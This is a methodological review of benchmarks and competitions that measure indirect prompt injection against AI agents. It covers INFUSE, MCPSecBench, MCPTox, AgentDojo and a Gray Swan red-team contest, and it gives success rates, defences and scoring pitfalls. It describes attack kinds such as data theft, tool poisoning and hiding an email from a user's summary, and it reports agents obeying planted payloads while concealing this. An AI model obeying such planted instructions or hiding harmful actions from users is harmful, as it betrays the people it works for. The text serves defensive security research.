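Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran all the main tests in *INFUSE* with Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is the command line. The model writes one command per turn, and the harness runs it and returns the output. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a project. Each task runs in an isolated container with a limit of 20 to 60 turns and $1 to $3 in model fees.

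The 56 hand-written attacks in INFUSE are designed to steal or tamper with data, gain extra privileges, weaken the system's safeguards or install malicious software. The payloads appear in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output. INFUSE therefore measures indirect prompt injection through what the agent reads while working, and its rates don't cover poisoned tool descriptions.

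The researchers ran each attack only on tasks with a suitable place for it, which produced 26,220 undefended runs across 19 models. The mean ASR, with each model weighted equally, was 19.6% when judged by GPT-4o-mini and 15.4% when measured by programs that looked for concrete traces such as changed credentials. GPT-4o-mini missed some successful attacks that human annotators caught. Weighting by the number of runs lowers the 19.6% to about 19.2%.

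| Model | Runs | ASR, model judge | ASR, program | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 599 | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,832 | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,962 | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1,599 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,691 | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
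| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 799 | 23.2% | 18.5% | 60.0% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,850 | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,960 | 20.9% | 14.6% | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 94 | 20.2% | 16.0% | 32.5% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,977 | 18.7% | 11.8% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 519 | 18.5% | 9.8% | not measured | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 706 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
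| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,599 | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,622 | 13.8% | 9.8% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,599 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 814 | 10.4% | 6.9% | 65.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1,599 | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,800 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,599 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

The two task columns use the model judge's verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, but a cost cap cut its runs short, so the figure is not evidence of resistance. The models also didn't all face the same mix of tasks and attacks, which makes small differences between them hard to interpret. GPT-5's results are worrying because it obeyed about a quarter of the payloads and still completed 94.3% of the users' tasks. A user who checked only the finished work would often have noticed nothing wrong.

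The task mattered about as much as the model. Averaged across models, the attack success rate ranged from 4.6% for an image-processing task to 51.6% for a technical-writing task.

### Changing the text around the task

Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on five models, and several of the defences could be added to any harness. They used 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, so the mean attack success rate without a defence was high, at 58.2%.

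Telling the model to follow only the user's original instruction and repeating this after every output reduced the mean to 14.3%. Putting labelled markers around each output, with a short warning, reduced it to 25.7%. Paraphrasing the outputs to remove anything that looked like a command left it at 41.9% and raised the rate for two of the five models. Two separate safety classifiers, which blocked outputs they flagged as malicious, left it at about 44%.

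The repeated instruction produced a 44-point drop with the same models, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest models in the table. However, the researchers had selected tasks on which a defence could make a large difference. For four of the models, they tested the first three defences on only seven of the tasks, so the comparison with the undefended runs isn't exact. They also kept the payloads fixed, and an attacker who knew about the instruction could try to write payloads that get past it.

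The repeated instruction raised completion of ordinary tasks by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Developers who adopt the instruction should therefore test it on the model they plan to use.

Restricting what the agent could do was less successful. The researchers adapted two existing systems, Progent and CaMeL, to block command-line commands that the user's task did not call for. Neither measurably reduced the attack success rate. The Progent version raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 6.5% to 27.1% and cut task completion by roughly two-thirds or more for three of the four models with reported figures. The original systems may work better with structured tools, since a single command on a command line can do almost anything.

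Changing the model itself had a clearer effect. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models trained to resist injection, cut the ASR from 29.6% to 7.8% at the 70-billion-parameter size.

### Replaying successful attacks in commercial products

Nguyen and colleagues then took attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent and repeated them in Claude Code and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same model and task. Both products give the model structured tools instead of a bare command line. The attacks worked again in 102 of 456 replays (22.4%).

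| Product and model | ASR in Mini-SWE-Agent | Replays | Worked again | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.5% | 25 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Code, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 122 | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 53.0% | 98 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 118 | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 Nano | 11.6% | 43 | 9.3% | 46.5% |
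| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 50 | 16.0% | 56.0% |

The first column of rates differs from the main table because it covers only 20 of the 56 attacks. The replays also include runs that are not in the main table, which has only 94 runs for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, while the replays cover 98 successes for that model.

It would be wrong to read 22.4% as the ASR of Claude Code or Codex CLI. It is a conditional rate: the share of attacks that work in the second harness, given that they had already worked in the first. The researchers didn't replay the attacks that had failed, and some of those might have worked in the new harness. The full rate would be:

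ASR in the product = (share that worked before × share of those that work again) + (share that failed before × share of those that now work)

For GPT-4o-mini in Claude Code, the first part is 46.5% × 18.9%, or about 8.8%, if the replayed attacks are typical. The second part is 53.5% times an unknown number, so the full rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 62%.

Even the drop from 100% to 22.4% isn't entirely due to the new harness. Some attacks that succeed once will fail when repeated under the same conditions, and because Nguyen and colleagues replayed only successful attacks, those failures count toward the drop. Rerunning the same 456 cases in Mini-SWE-Agent would show how many succeed twice there, but they don't report that figure.

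GPT-4o-mini accounts for 240 of the 456 replays, including 90 cases that count twice because they ran in both products. It completed few of the users' tasks in either product. Some of its apparent resistance may just be an older model's difficulty with unfamiliar tools.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that model rankings may not carry over between harnesses, since the models with the highest original attack success rates weren't always those whose attacks transferred best. In Claude Code, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 worked again more often than attacks on GPT-4o-mini. The warning is sound, but the replays don't show the rankings reversing. Multiplying each model's original success rate by its replay success rate gives 2.7% for Haiku, 8.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.9% for Gemini, the same order as in Mini-SWE-Agent. The Codex CLI models also keep their order. A reversal would have to come from the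 attacks that failed the first time, which nobody replayed.

### Three commercial platforms

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, started with commercial platforms. They tested Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the coding agent Cursor on its automatic model setting. They ran 17 types of attack 15 times each. Several of these, such as intercepting network traffic, succeeded every time on all three platforms and don't depend on whether a model obeys a payload. Four are closer to the subject here:

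| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rug pull | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Tool shadowing | 20.0% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Indirect prompt injection in a file | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |

This benchmark uses "tool poisoning" more narrowly, to mean that the attacker writes a description that makes the agent choose the malicious tool over an honest one. All three platforms failed every trial, but the trials repeated one attack, so this failure rate can't be compared with the rates from Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios.

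A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the agent detected the attack, which may have failed for other reasons. Yang and colleagues report a 6.7% rate for tool shadowing on Cursor and record the other 93.3% as refusals, but they explain in their case study that Cursor restricts repeated or sequential tool calls within a turn, which stopped the attack from finishing. OpenAI's 0% for indirect prompt injection is even more misleading, because the model tried to carry out the planted command but every attempt ended in a file-path error. If the judge had counted attempts, OpenAI would have ranked among the most vulnerable of the three platforms on this attack instead of the safest.

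The model and the platform changed together in these tests, so a difference between Claude Desktop and Cursor could come from either. Cursor's automatic setting makes the cause even harder to identify because the results aren't tied to a named model.

### Minimal harness or finished product

A minimal common harness is better for comparing models because the researcher can see the whole prompt, give every model the same tools, and keep the code unchanged for later models. It still isn't neutral. Mini-SWE-Agent requires exactly one command per reply, in a fixed format, and Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of its tasks even without an attack. Rates measured with a common harness also leave out any protection a vendor has built into its own product.

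A company deciding whether to adopt Claude Code or Cursor should test the product itself, with the model, settings and approval rules its staff would use. The result applies only to that combination and version, and an update to the model or the surrounding software may change it. The test can't separate the model's effect from the software's. If a test program approves every tool call, the researcher should report that, because an attentive user might have stopped some of the attacks.

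Researchers can run one model in several products to find out how much the product contributes. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes November 2025 tests of seven MCP clients, four of which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Any consistent difference between those four on the same attacks would point to the client, but it wouldn't identify the feature responsible. To identify that feature, researchers would have to switch off one feature at a time, which vendors don't always allow.

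A researcher who wants to apply results from a minimal harness to a product should run every attack in both, including attacks that failed in the minimal harness, and should also run the same tasks without an attack. This can be inexpensive. Nguyen and colleagues spent about $135 on commercial models for an earlier version of INFUSE with 38,637 attack runs, though they ran the open models on their own hardware and the figure excludes GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

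## Scoring runs and computing the rate

Each finished run gives the researcher a transcript of what the agent read, which tools it called and what it told the user. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found a lack of universally comparable metrics beyond the attack success rate (ASR). Even the ASR is not fully comparable, because the same transcripts can give rates more than 20 percentage points apart.

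### Four outcomes and several rates

In MCPTox, Wang and colleagues sort the scorable runs into four outcomes:

- **Success:** the agent calls a legitimate tool to carry out the attacker's action.
- **Ignored:** the agent does what the user asked, and the payload has no visible effect.
- **Direct execution:** the agent calls the poisoned tool itself.
- **Refused:** the agent identifies the planted instruction as malicious or suspicious and declines to follow it.

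InjecAgent divides the number of successful attacks by the number of valid outputs, and later work does the same. Some agents produce a lot of invalid output, and counting it as resistance would make an unreliable agent look safe.

Suppose that a model produces 300 successes, 150 direct executions, 420 ignored payloads, 10 refusals and 120 invalid outputs in 1,000 runs. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the rule matters:

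| What counts as a success | Runs counted | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | All | 300 ÷ 1,000 | 30.0% |
| Success only | Valid | 300 ÷ 880 | 34.1% |
| Success or direct execution | Valid | 450 ÷ 880 | 51.1% |

The 30.0% rate suits a company that wants to know how often such attacks would have harmed it, since a run that breaks down usually doesn't help the attacker. A researcher studying how the model behaves when it works properly would prefer 34.1%. But using that figure means assuming that the invalid runs would have turned out like the others, which is doubtful if the model breaks down mostly on difficult cases. If all 120 invalid runs had been successful attacks, the rate would be 42.0% of all runs. Publishing the five counts lets readers calculate the rate they need.

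Whether to count direct execution as a success makes a bigger difference. Wang and colleagues count it as a failed attack because it isn't stealthy, though they also call it highly risky. It made up 18.9% of the failures. If that share held for all 20 model settings, counting direct execution as a success would raise the average ASR from 36.5% to about 48.5%. This estimate is rough because their breakdown of failures covers only the models that refused at least once.

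Shaikh and Montaruli counted similar behaviour as a success when the call contained the attacker's address. MCPTox's rule makes sense for studying the misuse of trusted tools, but when an agent calls an attacker's tool, the user may still lose any data the call contains.

### Few refusals, many failed attacks

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate in MCPTox, at less than 3%. Wang and colleagues take this as strong evidence that existing safety training is insufficient against tool poisoning. But the model's average ASR was 34.3%, so nearly two-thirds of the attacks on it failed, almost all without a refusal. In the invented example, the model refuses in 1.1% of valid runs, but 65.9% of the attacks fail.

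An agent can resist a payload without refusing anything. It may treat the planted text as irrelevant and continue with the user's task, as most users would want, or it may overlook the payload or fail to connect it with the request. The "ignored" label covers all these cases, so a large number of ignored payloads is weak evidence that the model can recognise an attack. A verbal objection doesn't prove resistance either, because Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified a payload as an injection and then obeyed it.

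The refusal rate also depends on the definition. In INFUSE, the model judge recorded refusals in at most 1.0% of any model's runs. When Nguyen and colleagues had people label a sample, the annotators judged that the agent had recognised the payload as illegitimate and not acted on it in 34 of 211 runs (16%). The sample included runs with defences and an extra share of disputed runs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the judge was also told to label an agent "not compromised" if it named an injection and declined it, which probably kept many such runs out of the refusal rate.

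### How far an attack has to get

A researcher can count an attack as successful when the agent attempts a harmful call, when it contacts the attacker's server, or only when that server receives a secret. In the cross-framework study by Shaikh and Montaruli, the attack success rate (ASR) is 22.9% if any of these outcomes counts and 2.8% if only a confirmed theft counts.

The right threshold depends on the attack. If the payload changes the recipient of a payment, the harm is done once the call runs, but a stolen SSH key still has to be sent out. MCPTox includes attacks of each kind and applies the same threshold to both, so its average combines completed attacks with incomplete ones.

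A threshold based on stolen secrets would miss an agent that deleted the user's files. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that they didn't measure this kind of damage. A benchmark with several kinds of attack needs a separate definition of success for each, and ideally a separate rate.

### Programs and models as judges

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour. Of these, 28 score the runs with fixed rules, seven use a model as the judge, and five use a mixture of methods or human-written rubrics.

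A scoring program always gives the same result on the same evidence, but it detects only the traces its author thought to look for. A model judge can read the whole transcript and detect an attack that succeeded in an unexpected way. But the transcript contains the payload, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that an attack strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

Nguyen and colleagues scored INFUSE both ways. Their model judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether the payload had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, whereas the programs needed concrete evidence. The verdicts, including those on runs with defences, were as follows:

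| | Program found success | Program found no success |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge found success** | 5,206 | 3,367 |
| **Judge found no success** | 1,022 | 31,030 |

The paper describes this as a comparison of 41,824 runs, but the counts add up to 40,625. Based on these counts, the ASR would be 21.1% using the judge and 15.3% using the programs. It would be 12.8% if both had to score an attack as successful and 23.6% if either was enough.

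The researchers read 50 of the disputed runs. When only the judge counted a run as a success, the agent had usually begun to pursue the attacker's goal without completing it. When only the program did, the agent had usually taken an action that happened to match the pattern but that it would have taken anyway, such as writing a file. So the judge's rate is higher partly because it includes incomplete attempts. A developer might care about any influence on the agent, while a company estimating its losses might count only completed changes.

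The choice of judge can also change how the models rank. GPT-5.4 was slightly more resistant than Gemma 3 27B according to GPT-4o-mini, but twice as vulnerable according to the programs.

### Checking the judge

The percentage of runs on which two judges agree can be misleading. Most attacks fail, so two judges who usually answer "no success" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

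kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Nguyen and colleagues had three people label 219 INFUSE runs without seeing the model judge's verdicts. The annotators agreed well with one another (kappa 0.85). The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with their consensus on about 82% of the runs. Given how often the judge and the annotators each found a success, they would have agreed on about 62% by chance, so the judge's kappa is (82 − 62) ÷ (100 − 62), or 0.53. The judge missed 24 of the 60 attacks that the annotators considered successful.

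The researchers also tried a committee of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that decided by majority vote. Its kappa with the human consensus was 0.92. On a separate sample of 2,996 runs, the kappa between pairs of committee members ranged from 0.79 to 0.83. Agreement between models shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but they could all make the same mistakes, so the comparison with people is the more important check.

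The missed attacks in the human sample don't establish that INFUSE's main figure, an average ASR of 19.6% according to GPT-4o-mini, is too low. The researchers deliberately took 100 of the sample's 219 runs from those on which the committee members had disagreed, so it contains a much larger share of difficult cases than the benchmark as a whole. The main figure is slightly too high when compared with the committee's majority verdicts. On the 2,996 runs, GPT-4o-mini found successes in 19.5%, while the majority found them in 17.6%.

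Two further checks show how much verdicts from the single judge, GPT-4o-mini, can shift. It repeated its verdict on only 90.2% of 388 runs that it scored twice. Compared with the other two judges, it was also 2.4 points more lenient towards models from OpenAI, its developer, than towards other models. Neither problem could explain the gap between INFUSE's lowest and highest rates, 3.2% and 41.9%, but either could affect a comparison between two models a few points apart.

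### AgentDojo's three measures

In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues scored runs with programs instead of model judges. The agents work in simulated environments, such as an inbox or a bank account, whose contents change as the agent acts. Each user task has a program that examines the agent's answer and the environment before and after the run. Each attacker task has another that checks whether the attacker's goal was met. In banking, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account.

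The 629 test cases come from pairing every user task with every attacker task in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| **Total** | **97** | **27** | **629** |

Researchers still use AgentDojo. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models. The benchmark's size can vary, so citations should give the version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

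Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted ASR** is the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Utility under attack and targeted ASR needn't add up to 100%, because an agent can fail the user without helping the attacker. A payload that only confuses the agent lowers utility under attack but leaves targeted ASR at zero. Most of the models tested lost 10 to 25 points of utility under attack.

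The two utility scores behind that loss weight the environments differently. Each banking task counts once towards benign utility but nine times towards utility under attack, while each workspace task counts once and then six times. Banking therefore makes up 16% of the first measure and 23% of the second. If an agent is unusually good or bad at banking, part of the difference between its two scores will come from this change in weight. Comparing the scores within each environment avoids the problem.

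The utility figures also help interpret a low ASR. Suppose one agent completes 80% of its users' tasks and has an ASR of 20%, while another completes 10% and has an ASR of 4%. The second agent may have a lower ASR only because it fails at the attacker's tasks for the same reason it fails at its users' tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that models with low utility often fail to achieve the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked.

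*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests. If the second agent completes only 5% of them this way, an ASR of 4% is close to the most an attacker could achieve. If it completes 60%, the low ASR is much better evidence of resistance.

Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks in their review measure only safety. Twelve report safety and utility separately, three combine them into one score, and one tests whether agents refuse harmless requests. Separate figures are more useful than a combined score, because a reader can see whether a model improved by resisting more attacks or by completing more work.

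Scores can also be read backwards. AgentDojo's security function checks whether the attacker's goal has been met, so a positive result means the attack succeeded. Li and colleagues calculated their AgentDojo rates as one minus "security" and reported an ASR of 100% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They attribute this to capable agents following every instruction, including planted ones. But if their "security" value is the output of AgentDojo's function, the rates are inverted and these models resisted every attack. All three obeyed none of the 50 InjecAgent payloads in the same study, so the direction needs checking before anyone relies on the AgentDojo rates.

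### Confidence intervals and repeated templates

Even with perfect scoring, a rate from a limited number of cases is only an estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* from *n* independent runs is approximately:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The invented model's 300 successes in 880 valid runs give a rate of 34.1% ± 3.1 points, or 31.0% to 37.2%. If the researcher repeated the experiment many times with new, independent cases of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

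The formula fails when there are no successes, because it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval is a common alternative that works better near 0% and 100%. In the InjecAgent tests by Li and colleagues, 10 of the 12 models obeyed none of their 50 payloads. The Wilson interval for each runs from 0% to 7%, so the test can't distinguish a model that never obeys from one that obeys about one payload in 20.

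Small samples also make other comparisons uncertain. In the Claude Code replays by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks worked again more often on Claude Haiku 4.5 than on GPT-4o-mini. But Haiku had only 25 replays, so its interval is wide (14.3% to 47.6%) and includes nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's (12.9% to 26.7%). The data don't show which model's attacks transfer better.

All of these intervals assume independent cases, and cases built from one template aren't independent. Suppose a template presents every payload as a security check, and the model ignores anything presented that way. Nearly all of a hundred attacks built from this template will fail, and the hundredth will add almost nothing to what the first few showed. The same can happen with cases that share a server, as in MCPTox, or a user request, as in InjecAgent.

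Statisticians can estimate how many independent cases a grouped sample is worth by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). If the invented model's 880 valid runs came from 44 servers with 20 cases each, and *r* was 0.2, they would be worth only about 183 independent runs. The interval would widen to 27.2%–41.0%.

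This calculation works for servers because there are many of them. Three attack patterns are too few to estimate how much the rate would change with a fourth. The researcher can give a rate for each pattern and state that the overall interval applies only to attacks like these.

Repeating the same cases doesn't show how much the rate depends on which cases were chosen. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their experiment, the overall ASR differed by only 0.1 points. That is good evidence that the result is repeatable, but both runs used the same 45 scenarios, and a new set could give a substantially different rate.

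## Setting the attacker's strength and number of attempts

A real attacker can use kinds of attack that a test leaves out, and can keep rewriting a payload until it works. The researcher therefore has to decide what the simulated attacker knows about the agent, whether it can revise an attack that fails, and how many attempts it gets. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.7% with one attempt and 63% with 100 attempts.

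### What a fixed list can establish

Suppose a test tries ten payloads in each scenario, and at least one works in 20% of the scenarios. That 20% is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker could try the same ten payloads and then write more. But if the list contains only attacks that have already succeeded somewhere, the average payload's success rate may overstate how often an ordinary attacker's first try would work.

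The bound also becomes less useful over time, as developers train new models against known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leaves out two of the company's earlier injection tests because recent models' scores were too close to perfect for the tests to be informative.

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about an earlier competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, Zou argued that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security. Gray Swan has an interest in that conclusion because it runs competitions as the alternative, but the evidence supports his argument, including the tests of GPT-5.4 in which Guo and colleagues succeeded only with a trained attacker. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences whose reported ASR was 0%.

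### Fixed text, automated search and people

In an automated search, a program writes a payload, runs the agent on it and checks what the agent did, then tries new payloads until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. The attacker is often a language model trained for the job, such as GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained through self-play, according to TechRepublic. A human red team does the same work by hand, usually trying more inventive attacks but fewer of them.

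| | Fixed text | Automated search | Human red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Rashidi's 460 runs cost about 36 cents | Model fees for every attempt, plus the work of building the attacker | $40,000 in prizes for one competition, $300,000 for another |
| Repeatability | Anyone with the text can rerun it | Good with the same attacker, which is often private | Others can rerun the attacks but not the search |
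| Fairness between models | Same text for all, but perhaps written with one model in mind | Same budget for all, but the attacker may suit some models better | Skill and effort vary |

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe had a $40,000 prize pool, which comes to about 15 cents per attempt, or $4.63 per successful attack. These figures exclude model fees, the organisers' time and the work of participants who won nothing. Gray Swan later relaunched its contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

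Automated search can make comparisons fairer by giving every model the same number of attempts. But OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red and also tests them with it, so a good score partly reflects practice against that attacker. For its fixed jailbreak tests, which check whether users can get around a model's restrictions, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training. Doing the same for its injection tests would make those results easier to interpret.

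Gray Swan combines the methods by saving the attacks that people find and running them on later models. This makes the human attacks repeatable, but the saved attacks are a fixed list and no longer adapt to the model being tested.

### The 2026 public competition

Gray Swan hosted the competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI developers. It published the results in March 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and CAISI. In a post published by NIST, CAISI described such competitions as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under adversarial pressure.

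Each scenario was an unfinished conversation in which the agent had already started on a user's task. A participant wrote the payload into a gap in the last piece of outside content, such as a tool output, a file or a web page. The model then took one turn, in which it could call tools several times. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wanted the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

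Like InjecAgent's, this design guarantees that the agent reads the payload. None of the payloads were in tool descriptions, so the results don't cover tool poisoning. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved ordinary tools, 15 involved coding and eight involved operating a graphical interface. Four of them belonged to a pilot round, which Dziemian and colleagues left out of the main results.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time:

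- Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts.
- Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5% of about 12,000.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to it, at 1.0% and 1.3%.

The overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts. Participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. As a share of submissions, the rate would be 12.8%. Because Dziemian and colleagues divided by attempts, careless experiments and successful attacks that participants neglected to submit both lower the rate. The absolute rates therefore depend on the participants' habits as well as on the models.

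Comparisons between the models are more informative. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so a model's reputation could not easily attract or discourage attackers. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and those with high rates did not face noticeably more. Effort was still uneven, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Any participant could also adapt a strategy that had worked on one model to attack another.

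This concentration also affects the error bars. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the ASR in the ordinary tool scenarios. An interval this narrow assumes that every attempt is independent, but a few people wrote most of the attempts and often reused their own work. One participant's family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

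Gray Swan turned extended reasoning off for most models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also asked vendors to switch off any separate filters, so the rates apply to the models without those filters, and products built on them may do better.

### Concealment and the attacker's knowledge

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a model judge scored the reply. Seven other scenarios used only the program, and two used only the judge.

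Dziemian and colleagues argue that a hidden attack is more dangerous because users tend to read the final reply rather than the long log of tool calls. That is reasonable, but requiring the reply to hide the attack makes these rates hard to compare with those from AgentDojo or MCPTox, which have no such requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives its ASR of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attempts with a harmful action passed that check. Dividing its ASR of 0.5% by that share suggests it took the harmful action in about 2.1% of attempts.

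Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 on the published rates, and about eight times as vulnerable counting only the action. Part of Opus 4.5's lead comes from replies that would have alerted the user. Those alerts are valuable if the user can still undo the damage, but much less so if the agent has already sent the money.

The attackers also knew far more than most real ones would. They could read the whole conversation before writing the payload, knew which tool call they needed the agent to make, and could see which tools it had used so far, though not the full tool definitions. Someone who plants a payload on a public web page usually knows none of this.

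The extra knowledge pushes the rates up, so Dziemian and colleagues call them an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That claim is too strong, because the concealment requirement and averaging over thousands of poor attempts both push the rates down. A skilled attacker with the same knowledge could well beat the crowd's average of 0.5% against Opus 4.5.

### Attacks that work on other models

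To measure transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks, at most nine per combination of model and scenario, on all 13 models and two others.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | ASR on Claude Opus 4.5 | ASR on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
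| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had succeeded against the most robust model worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses would do best to develop the attack on the most robust model available.

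The same-model figure matters as a baseline because a successful attack doesn't always work a second time. Successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Nguyen and colleagues had no same-model baseline for the attacks they replayed in commercial products.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Differences between scenarios could also explain part of the pattern, because Opus 4.5 failed in relatively few of them, and those may have been the easiest to attack on every model. The transfer rates pool all the scenarios, so they can't distinguish a strong attack from an easy scenario. Comparing attacks from different models within the same scenario would help, but the samples would be small because only 44 attacks came from Opus 4.5.

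The asymmetry is a problem for anyone who builds a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan published 95 successful attacks on Qwen3 VL and chose ones that had not worked on any closed model, presumably to avoid helping attackers. A researcher who ran only these attacks on the same closed models would probably find a success rate close to zero, and could easily mistake it for evidence of robustness.

New models also have an advantage in a test of saved attacks, because nobody wrote the attacks for them. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models that Dziemian and colleagues added after the competition, obeyed 16% of the saved attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But 344 of the attacks had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 worked again, its rate on the remaining attacks would still be about 37%, so most of the improvement seems real. The test doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would do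 against people attacking it directly.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Attacks on Opus 4.5 in the competition succeeded at a rate of 0.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 4.9% of the time, and at least once in 100 attempts 39% of the time.

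The competition's data show that this formula can overestimate how many scenarios attackers break. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. At a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, the formula gives an 80% chance of breaking any one scenario, so participants should have broken about 30 of the 37, but they broke 13.

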